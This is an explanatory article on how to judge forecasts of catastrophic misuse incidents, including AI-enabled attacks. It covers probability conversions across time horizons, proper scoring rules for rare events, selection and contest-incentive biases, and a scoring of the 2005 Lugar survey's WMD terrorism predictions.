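# How well experts forecast catastrophic misuse incidents, and how to judge warnings about AI

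## What a forecast of a catastrophic incident is

A catastrophic misuse incident is a single event in which people deliberately use a technology to cause mass death or very large economic damage. Examples would include terrorists exploding a nuclear weapon in a city, a group starting a pandemic on purpose, or hackers cutting off a country's electricity for weeks. Officials, academics and companies have predicted events like these for decades, and many now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) makes such attacks more likely.

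Such predictions are hard to check. The events are rare, so there are few cases to test them against, and forecasters often don't say what would have to happen, or by when, for their predictions to be right.

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. A warning is meant to prompt action and may or may not contain a forecast. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column for the news site Axios, reported that more than 50 leaders in government, business and technology unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The journalists wrote this "neither to forecast nor frighten", and it is only a warning, because without a definition of highly disruptive, people in 2028 could not agree on whether the attacks had qualified. They also quoted Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge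 fund, which was managing money on the assumption of a "one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". That is nearly a forecast, since it has a probability and a deadline and lacks only an amount of damage that counts as destabilizing.

### From capability to incident

Arguments about AI and misuse often run together four different claims:

- An AI system can do something that would be useful in an attack.
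- Access to the system gives attackers uplift, meaning that they can do more with it than they could without it.
- Somebody will attempt such an attack.
- An attack will succeed, and do more than a stated amount of damage, by a stated date.

Only the last of these claims is a forecast of an incident. The others are about earlier steps toward one, and each can be true even if the next is false.

Most of the hard evidence concerns capability, because AI companies can test it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself. Capabilities are the source of risk, but the risk also depends on how attackers behave, whom they target and what path leads to the harm.

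*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains from AI over search engines, open documents and ordinary software. A chatbot that repeats what any search engine would find therefore gives no uplift, even though it has the capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides uplift into a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and access to richer and better-defended victims.

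Claims about uplift are easy to misread as predictions. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build weapons of mass destruction "if they were to try". Anthropic was saying that the model might help someone who tried. It gave no probability of an attack, so years without one would not show that it was wrong.

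A forecast of a catastrophic attack depends partly on how likely anyone is to attempt one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technologies to sophisticated ones, and that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says he would bet against biological attacks starting the instant they become widely possible, but he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" across millions of people and a few years. The disagreement is about how much a very large number of capable people offsets the very small chance that any one of them acts. Amodei doesn't give a figure for the number of people or the chance.

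To get from these pieces to a forecast, someone has to multiply. Murray and colleagues model risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They also cite a coarser formula from Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A person can be nearly certain that a capability exists and still think the incident is very unlikely. In a made-up example, someone is 90% sure that the capability exists, puts the chance of misuse this year at 5% if it does, and gives any misuse a 10% chance of doing the harm. Multiplying these gives a forecast of 0.45%.

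Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled one narrow case, in which one to five people deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. If AI systems pass two defined thresholds of laboratory and planning help, the number of people with the necessary skills rises elevenfold in the model, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of such an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because each newly skilled person is less likely to try than those who already had the skills. The 1.0% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range that runs from 0.15%, the same as the central estimate without AI, to 13%.

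Even after a dramatic test result, there is a 99% chance of no such epidemic in any given year, by Righetti's central estimate. The added risk still amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which is why a very unlikely event can be worth a warning.

### What makes a forecast gradable

A forecast's horizon is the period it covers, which is one year for Bridgewater's. Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has occurred. They matter most when something happens that resembles the event but doesn't quite match it.

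In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release because the models had already been released, though many readers would have counted it.

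The yearly State of AI report predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* concludes that the campaign demonstrated the capability but did not fulfill the prediction, because members of Congress sent letters but no emergency session followed.

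The criteria also include a damage threshold, which differs between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm, so its death threshold is 20,000 times higher. Forecasts also cover different kinds of events. The institute's median expert gave its event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, but the question covered accidents as well as attacks. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate weaponization lower. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic attack alone.

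Some forecasts use words instead of numbers, and people can read the same words as very different odds. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, gives an example. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, but the questioner had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

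To address this, Kent made a chart that tied words to numbers, each with a margin: "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on making it official. The problem extended beyond one board. Wark's survey of people who used such terms, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

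Even an agreed meaning for "likely" would settle only a forecast's probability, not its deadline or the size of the event it covers. In May 2026 Britain's national terrorism threat level was "severe", which ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines as "an attack is highly likely". The definition sets no minimum size for the attack, and according to the British government's *Terrorism and national emergencies*, the levels have no expiry date. That may be fine for deciding how many guards to post, but it means no month or year without an attack could count against the forecast. "Imminent" has the same defect, and it is worse because the word sounds like a deadline. When a year passes without an attack, the speaker can reply that the attack is still imminent.

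### Converting between one year and many

Base rates and hazard rates help compare forecasts that cover different periods. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. For example, three attacks in 30 years give a base rate of one a decade, or roughly 10% a year. A hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Someone who accepts that base rate but thinks AI has doubled the danger would put the hazard rate at 20%. Murray and colleagues similarly use base rates to estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much AI adds.

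Suppose the hazard rate is *h* every year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

p(n) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

and, going the other way, h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

Take a 29.2% chance over ten years, which was the average answer on nuclear attack in the 2005 Lugar survey of weapons specialists. The chance of no attack is 0.708, the tenth root of 0.708 is about 0.966, and so the annual figure is about 3.4%. In the other direction, 20% a year leaves a 0.8^10, or 10.7%, chance of ten quiet years, which makes 89% over the decade. (Multiplying 20% by ten would give 200%.)

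| Chance per year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 3.4% | 16% | 29% | 58% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 33.3% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row shows Bridgewater's estimate of a one-in-three chance of an attack within a year. If that risk stayed the same for five years, an attack would be close to certain. Anyone who accepts the one-year figure but doubts the five-year figure must therefore think the danger will soon pass.

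Calling an event "a matter of time" doesn't indicate how soon it is likely to happen. By the formula, p(n) approaches 100% over time at any constant hazard above zero, so the phrase fits any such event. At 20% a year, the event becomes more likely than not in the fourth year, but at 0.15% a year that takes about 460 years.

All of this assumes a constant hazard, but people often disagree about whether the hazard from AI is constant. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point a year to 5% in the fifth. The five-year chance is then 14%, which the formula converts to 3% a year. That is three times the hazard in the first year and well below the hazard in the fifth. A critic who used the 3% to judge the forecast after one year without an incident would be too harsh. When the hazard changes, the chance of at least one incident is 1 minus the product of each year's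 chance of having none.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of the event by the end of 2050, which works out at about 3.9% a year if the rate is constant. At that rate, half of the 62% would fall before the end of 2035. When asked about timing, the median expert gave even odds by 2035, provided that the event happens at all. This is weak evidence that experts assume a constant yearly risk, because medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other. Still, an apparently constant risk is a little surprising for a technology that is improving so fast.

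### Hits, misses and single non-events

Once the deadline has passed, there are four possible outcomes. A warning is a hit if the event happened and a false alarm if it didn't. If nobody warned, the outcome is a miss if the event happened and a correct silence if it didn't. Correct silences are by far the most common and the least remembered. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, 132 forecasters considered whether a major cyberattack would make important use of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) before 2025. The community's final forecast was 0.4%, and the question resolved "No". This shows little skill, because a final forecast comes when almost no time is left for the event to happen.

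A probability fits into these categories only after someone picks a cutoff for action. A 30% forecast counts as an alarm for a minister who acts on anything above 20%, but not for one who waits for 50%.

One quiet outcome doesn't settle whether a 30% forecast was right, since a forecaster who gives 30% expects nothing to happen seven times in ten. But it is some evidence against the forecast. Suppose a rival had said 3%, and an observer initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right. The rival gave a 97% chance of no attack and the first forecaster gave 70%, so the observer's confidence in the 30% forecast should fall from 50% to about 42%. Had the attack occurred, it would have risen to 91%. A single attack is therefore much stronger evidence against a low forecast than a quiet year is against a high one.

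Judging a forecaster more reliably requires many forecasts. Scoring formulas reward both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If one country in 20 suffers an attack, a forecaster who gave every country a 5% chance has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

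Most of the forecasts come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts, such as virologists or counterterrorism analysts, specialize in the subject. Superforecasters are generalists who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments. Hadshar describes a tournament on existential and catastrophic risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

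## Scoring probabilities for events that rarely happen

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the stated probability, q, and the outcome, X, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One obvious rule, which sets the penalty equal to the distance between q and X, gives forecasters a reason to understate the probability of rare events. Under this rule, the penalty for a 3% forecast is 0.03 in a year without an attack and 0.97 in a year with one. Someone who believes the chance is 3% therefore has an expected penalty of about 0.058 if they say 3% (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97), but only 0.03 if they say 0%.

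A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Two proper rules are in wide use, and for both of them a lower score is better:

Brier score = (q − X)²

Log score = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

If the true chance is p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can do nothing about p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so honesty pays. (Some authors double the Brier score or flip the signs so that higher is better. Neither changes who wins.)

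A forecaster's total log score over many cases is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the full set of outcomes. An observer can therefore use the difference between two forecasters' totals to work out how far to shift the odds in favor of one over the other.

### Quiet years are weak evidence

A decade without a catastrophic attack can provide little evidence about which of two forecasters is right, even when their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of an attack at 0.3% a year, forecaster B puts it at 3%, and neither changes the estimate over time. A's estimate implies a 97.0% chance of ten years without an attack (0.997^10), and B's implies a 73.7% chance (0.97^10). Dividing B's figure by A's gives 0.76, so after ten years without an attack, an observer who started at even odds should think there is a 43% chance that B is right.

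Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of an attack each year at 0.3%, forecaster B puts it at 3%, and we start with even odds on who is right. Each quiet year multiplies the odds in A's favor by 0.997/0.97, or about 1.028. Reaching 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / ln 1.028, or about 109 quiet years. Even if A is exactly right, there is a 28% chance that an attack interrupts a run that long. One attack multiplies the odds in B's favor by ten, which cancels the evidence from about 84 quiet years. No forecast about AI will stay fixed for anything close to a century.

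After the quiet decade, A's average Brier score is 0.000009 and B's is 0.0009. Both are close to 0, the best possible score, while someone who said 50% every year would have 0.25. Nearly anyone who gives low probabilities to rare events gets a score like A's or B's.

Forecasters of rare events can be right almost every time by always predicting that nothing will happen, as tornado forecasts from the 1880s show. Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 forecasts in 1884, of which 100 called for tornadoes, and claimed that 95.6 to 98.6% of them were accurate, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. Tornadoes followed in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, calls the episode a landmark in the history of checking forecasts. Finley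 did have some skill, though his accuracy percentage did not show this. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, rescored the forecasts and found them 36% better than random chance.

### One event in 71 years

Now suppose that A and B keep going for 71 years, and that one attack happens in that time.

| | A (0.3% a year) | B (3% a year) |
|---|---|---|
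| Brier score, year of the attack | 0.9940 | 0.9409 |
| Brier score, 70 quiet years | 0.0006 | 0.0630 |
| **Brier total** | **0.9946** | **1.0039** |
| Log score, year of the attack | 5.81 | 3.51 |
| Log score, 70 quiet years | 0.21 | 2.13 |
| **Log total** | **6.02** | **5.64** |

A wins on the Brier score and B wins on the log score. Both rules are proper and were applied to the same record, but they measure closeness differently. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities and the log score on relative ones. One attack in 71 years is a rate of 1.4% a year. A's forecast of 0.3% is off by 1.1 percentage points and B's forecast of 3% is off by 1.6, so A is closer in absolute terms. B is closer in relative terms, since 3% is about twice the observed rate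 and 0.3% is about a fifth of it.

If the single attack comes in a record of 60 years or less, B scores better under both rules, and if the record is 85 years or longer, A does. In between, the winner depends on the rule. The evidence is weak in any case, because the gap of 0.38 between the log totals means that B gave the record a probability only about 1.5 times as high as A did.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that forecasters should stop using the score. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson thinks this is clearly the wrong way round, because 1 in 400 is a decent attempt at a very small probability, while zero claims a certainty that will eventually prove wrong. Serafini and colleagues show that zero has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true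 chance, provided the true chance is below a half. If the real risk of an attack were 1% a year, someone who called attacks impossible would have a better expected Brier score than B.

At the opposite extreme, the log score gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who said 0% if the event happens, and no later success can repair it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) argues that this is sometimes appropriate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. The log score also penalizes forecasts that are above zero but too low, though less severely. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that the Brier score treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, while the log score is worse for the forecaster who was too confident in the likely outcome. If the true rate were 1.65%, A and B would each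 be off by 1.35 points. They would tie on the expected Brier score, but B would have the better expected log score.

Serafini and colleagues conclude that the choice of scoring rule should depend on the use, and that the log score may suit alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths. The log score also seems right for forecasts of catastrophic attacks, because the difference between 0.3% and 3% matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to spend on defenses but barely changes the Brier score.

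MacKay describes another proper rule, which treats "yes" and "no" differently on purpose:

score = X ln q + 1 − q

Here a higher score is better. Each year the forecaster receives 1 − q points, where q is the forecast probability, so a higher forecast reduces this amount slightly. If the event happens, the rule also adds ln q, which is negative and lowers the score a lot if q was tiny. If the true probability is p, the expected score is p ln q + 1 − q. This is highest when q = p, so the rule is proper.

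MacKay's example is an earthquake forecaster whose usual forecast is below one in a million. Raising it to one in ten costs a tenth of the usual pay. If an earthquake then strikes, the fine is ln 10, or 2.3, instead of 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million. The fine has no upper limit as the forecast approaches zero. In the 71-year record, A earns 64.98 and B earns 65.36, so B wins by almost the same margin as on the log score. The two rules nearly agree for small probabilities but differ for large ones. A forecaster who says 100% before a quiet year loses only that year's pay under MacKay's rule but gets an infinitely bad log score.

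### What a Brier score is made of

The average Brier score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that group k has N_k forecasts out of N, all of them q_k, and the event happened in a fraction f_k of them. Let f be the fraction for all the forecasts together. Then

Brier = (1/N) Σ N_k (q_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ N_k (f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

      = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

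Reliability measures calibration, and its best value is zero. Resolution measures discrimination, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event was.

The uncertainty term over the 71 years is 0.01389, and the average scores are 0.01401 for A and 0.01414 for B. The uncertainty term, which neither of them could influence, therefore makes up about 99% of A's score and 98% of B's. Both have zero resolution because each gave the same probability every year.

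Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado. If his forecasts are treated as probabilities of 100% and 0%, uncertainty is 0.0179, resolution is 0.0025 and reliability is 0.0186, which gives a score of 0.0339. That is worse than the 0.0182 he would have scored by never forecasting a tornado. If he had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.9% instead of "no tornado", he would have scored 0.0153. He could tell dangerous days from safe ones, but he lost that advantage by stating his forecasts as certainties.

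The natural comparison for a forecaster of rare events is someone who always states the base rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides the forecaster's Brier score by the base-rate forecaster's, so a result below 1 shows some knowledge beyond the base rate. Finley's yes-or-no calls come out at 1.9, and the hypothetical 28% version at 0.86. Someone who always says 50% is much easier to beat. Where it rains one day in ten, that person scores 0.25 and the base-rate forecaster scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.12 has beaten the first but done worse than the second.

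The base rate used for comparison should come from the record before the forecasts began. A rate worked out afterwards, such as one in 71, automatically beats A and B, because no constant forecast can score better than the observed frequency. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that, with few cases, even perfect probabilities can score worse than this benchmark by chance. MacKay adds that scores from sets of events with different frequencies can't be compared fairly. For example, a score of 0.001 on terrorist attacks doesn't make someone a better forecaster than a colleague who scores 0.15 on elections.

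### How many cases a comparison needs

Seismologists have worked out how much data it takes to tell which of two forecasts of rare events is better. They divide a region into small cells and forecast the chance of at least one earthquake in each. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts for 10,000 cells. One gave each cell a 0.1% chance, which implies about ten earthquakes in total, and the other gave each a 0.033% chance, which implies about three. They judged one forecast better only when the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

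Even with 10,000 cells, the Brier and log scores usually couldn't determine which of two forecasts, 0.1% or 0.033%, was better. When the true probability was 0.1%, the Brier score identified the correct forecast 21% of the time and the log score 30%. When it was 0.033%, both did so about 15% of the time. The wrong forecast almost never won, but in 70 to 85% of cases neither forecast did.

A and B are easier to separate because they differ tenfold and their event is more common. MacKay gives a way to estimate how many questions it takes to tell skill from luck. When events have a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has a 16% chance of outscoring, over 100 questions, someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. If B is right, the same approximation puts A's chance of being ahead at 2% after about 640 cases on the Brier score and about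 350 on the log score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why the log score does well here. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two forecasts, when one of them is true, compares the probabilities that each gave to the data.

Instead of waiting 350 years, a forecaster could collect 350 cases by covering 35 countries for ten years. But the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Earthquakes cluster in time and space, and attacks probably do too, since attackers copy one another and a new tool can reach many countries at once. The 350 cases might therefore provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

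Luck can also decide who wins a large forecasting contest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions about events with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers, so they got nearly the same score. Among the many less accurate contestants, a few scored better because their errors happened to push their forecasts toward the actual outcomes.

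The paradox is weaker when even the best contestants make sizable errors, and Aldous admits that the model unrealistically treats everyone's errors as independent. One-on-one comparisons are also much more reliable. In simulated tournaments, a contestant with a typical error of 5 points beat one with a typical error of 10 points 77% of the time. Doing well again on new questions is a better test of skill than winning once, and some forecasters in real tournaments have done so.

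### Grading only the disasters

All of this assumes that every forecast is scored. In public, people tend to judge forecasters only after something terrible has happened, which makes always predicting disaster a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

The researchers demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information. The other, whom they called the extremist, added the same large constant to each of the first forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When the researchers graded only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

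The effect also shows up in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. A flexible model forecast growth best overall, but a simpler one looked better when they graded only the worst quarters. Judged only on quarters of high inflation, all four models even seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, though forecasting further ahead should be harder.

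The 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public, but the Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake in the area was around 0.1% in the days before it happened. If such forecasts are accurate, a strong earthquake should follow about one in a thousand of them, so judging them fairly requires checking the other 999 as well.

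In the A and B example, grading only the year of the attack gives B the better score, but a third forecaster who said 100% every year would get a perfect score. Giving quiet years a small weight still rewards exaggeration. If a year with an attack counts w times as much as a quiet year, a forecaster who believes the probability of an attack is p does best by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). If w is 10, a forecaster who believes the probability is 3% does best by reporting about 24%.

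The opposite error is to grade only famous warnings that failed. If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 30% chance each, about 70 won't happen, and a critic who lists only those can make the forecaster look wrong every time. Judging people by such a list favors those who never warn about anything, even the disasters that do happen.

Lerch and colleagues argue that the only real remedy is to grade all the available cases. The problem comes from selecting cases by their outcome. Selecting forecasts by their stated probability is fair, for example by checking every warning of 30% or more, as long as the warnings that came true are included. Some proper scores put extra weight on extreme outcomes, but when few or no extreme events have occurred, they give the best score to the forecaster who assigned those events the lowest probability.

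### Prizes for the top score

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself, but most contests reward rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose A and B compete for a single prize, which goes to whoever has the better score after one year. If B honestly says 3%, B wins only if there is an attack, which B thinks has a 3% chance. If B instead says 0.2%, just below A's forecast, B wins if there is no attack, which B thinks has a 97% chance. So although B is more worried than A, B is more likely to win by reporting the lower probability.

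In a larger contest, the incentive can be to overstate the risk instead. Suppose 100 rivals all forecast zero, and one of them will be drawn at random to win if the event doesn't happen. If B also forecasts zero, B has about a 1% chance of winning. If B gives the highest forecast in the contest, B wins if the event happens, which is a 3% chance, so B should exaggerate.

The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results told the organizers that he had modeled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfectly informed forecaster against 30 others on five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time when two of the answers were distorted. The incentive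 to distort any one answer shrank greatly after about ten questions.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. Paying every forecaster in proportion to a proper score also encourages honesty, but paying a bonus for passing a threshold doesn't.

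Even without prizes, a platform can undermine a proper scoring rule by how it averages scores over time. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged Brier scores over the period for which a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the early forecasts made up the whole score, but otherwise they counted for only a small part of it. In their example, a year-long question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" at the end. The opening forecast with the best expected score was 74%, although the event had only a 10% chance of happening. A question about nuclear war over the next two years, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, would have had the same flaw.

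## Predictions of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction

Few forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD) have both a number and a deadline, but a 2005 survey collected forecasts with both for four kinds of weapon. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in weapons and national security. Eighty-five replied, including William Cohen, a former defense secretary, and James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) cautioned that this was not a scientific poll. He had picked people whose opinions he respected and left out officials then serving in the administration.

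The nuclear question covered "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", so an attack by a government would count. The other questions covered only attacks by terrorists. A biological or chemical attack had to be "major" and inflict "numerous fatalities". A radiological attack with a dirty bomb (ordinary explosives that scatter radioactive material) had to affect "a major portion of a city".

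| Attack | Five years: mean (median) | Ten years: mean (median) | Brier score of the ten-year mean if no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | 0.085 |
| Radiological | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | 0.158 |
| Biological | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | 0.106 |
| Chemical | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | 0.093 |

The experts disagreed widely, which the averages do not show. On a chemical attack within ten years, three experts answered 0% and three answered 100%. Four gave 100% for a nuclear attack. Some of the answers were also hard to reconcile. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which would mean no added risk after 2010.

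Lugar also reported that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He showed no calculation, and he noted that compounding the four risks would not give the total because they are not independent. If they were independent, the ten-year means would give 1 − (0.708 × 0.602 × 0.674 × 0.695), or 80%, and the five-year means would give 61%. The medians would give 67% over ten years and 48% over five, which round to Lugar's figures, so he may have compounded the medians despite his own warning.

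The combined risk is probably lower than it would be if the risks were independent, because if terrorists can get one of these weapons, they can probably get another. But it can't be lower than the largest single risk. The experts' average answers are therefore consistent with a combined risk anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Others soon misreported the survey's numbers. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later references to the survey. A headline from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, gave the 70% figure as the chance of nuclear terrorism alone. An academic paper on terror warnings reported the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States.

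### What counted as a chemical attack

The ten years ended between late 2014 and mid-2015. In that time, nobody attacked with a nuclear explosive, no dirty bomb affected a major part of a city, and no biological attack killed large numbers of people. The scores in the table therefore remain valid for those three questions.

The chemical question is harder to grade. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs designed to spread chlorine. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Peter Bergen, a journalist and historian of the war on terror, that people were dying in the blasts but "nobody is dying from chlorine" (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Read literally, the question could include these bombings, since they were terrorist attacks with a chemical and people died in them, but they don't count if the chemical itself has to cause the deaths.

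In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. This time the chemical itself caused the deaths, but Lugar's question was about terrorists, and the United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian government. The attack would clearly have counted if he had worded the question like the nuclear one, which covered any attack anywhere.

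The average chemical forecast has a Brier score of 0.093 if neither case counts and 0.483 if either does. Across all four questions, the panel's average score is 0.111 if neither counts and 0.208 if either does. A forecaster who gave each kind of attack a 10% chance would have scored 0.010 or 0.210. The panel therefore did either far worse than this forecaster or very slightly better, depending on how a reader interprets one phrase. Whether the 70% forecast of some WMD attack came true depends on the same phrase.

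Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, was one of the 85. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), he wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid. This was too harsh, because the group's highest five-year average was 27%, which means they had said each attack would probably not happen.

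The panel did much worse on a question that attracted less attention. Asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, 69 of 77 respondents said at least two, and the average answer was four. Only North Korea acquired them in that time. The median answer for 20 years was six, but by the middle of 2025 the count was still one at most. These forecasts were clearly wrong. The error also matters for the terrorism estimates, because terrorists might get a bomb from any new arsenal.

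### Other dated predictions

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has spent years collecting predictions of terrorism. His *Terror predictions* (2012) lists dozens of them with dates and sources, including several about nuclear attacks.

In April 1995 Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defense, wrote that without determined action there was "every reason to anticipate acts of nuclear terrorism" against American targets by 2000. No such attack happened, but his forecast can't be scored because he gave no probability. In a 2004 book he wrote that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not". The same year William Perry, a former defense secretary, put the chance of nuclear terrorism by 2010 at even, according to the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof. Mueller (2016),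 in *The 9/11 Anniversary*, reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin gave a 20% chance per year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or otherwise, which implies an 89% chance of at least one over ten years.

To judge how much the absence of an attack should count against each forecast, suppose that a rival forecaster gave the same event a 5% chance over the same period, and that an observer initially thought the two were equally likely to be right.

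| Forecast | Stated chance | Chance of no attack, if the forecaster was right | Observer's confidence in the forecaster afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's panel, nuclear attack, 2005–2015 | 29% | 71% | 43% |
| Perry, 2004–2010 | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Allison, 2004–2014 | 51% | 49% | 34% |
| Allison, 2004–2014 and 2015–2024 | 51% each time | 24% | 21% |
| Garwin, 2007–2017 | 20% a year | 11% | 10% |

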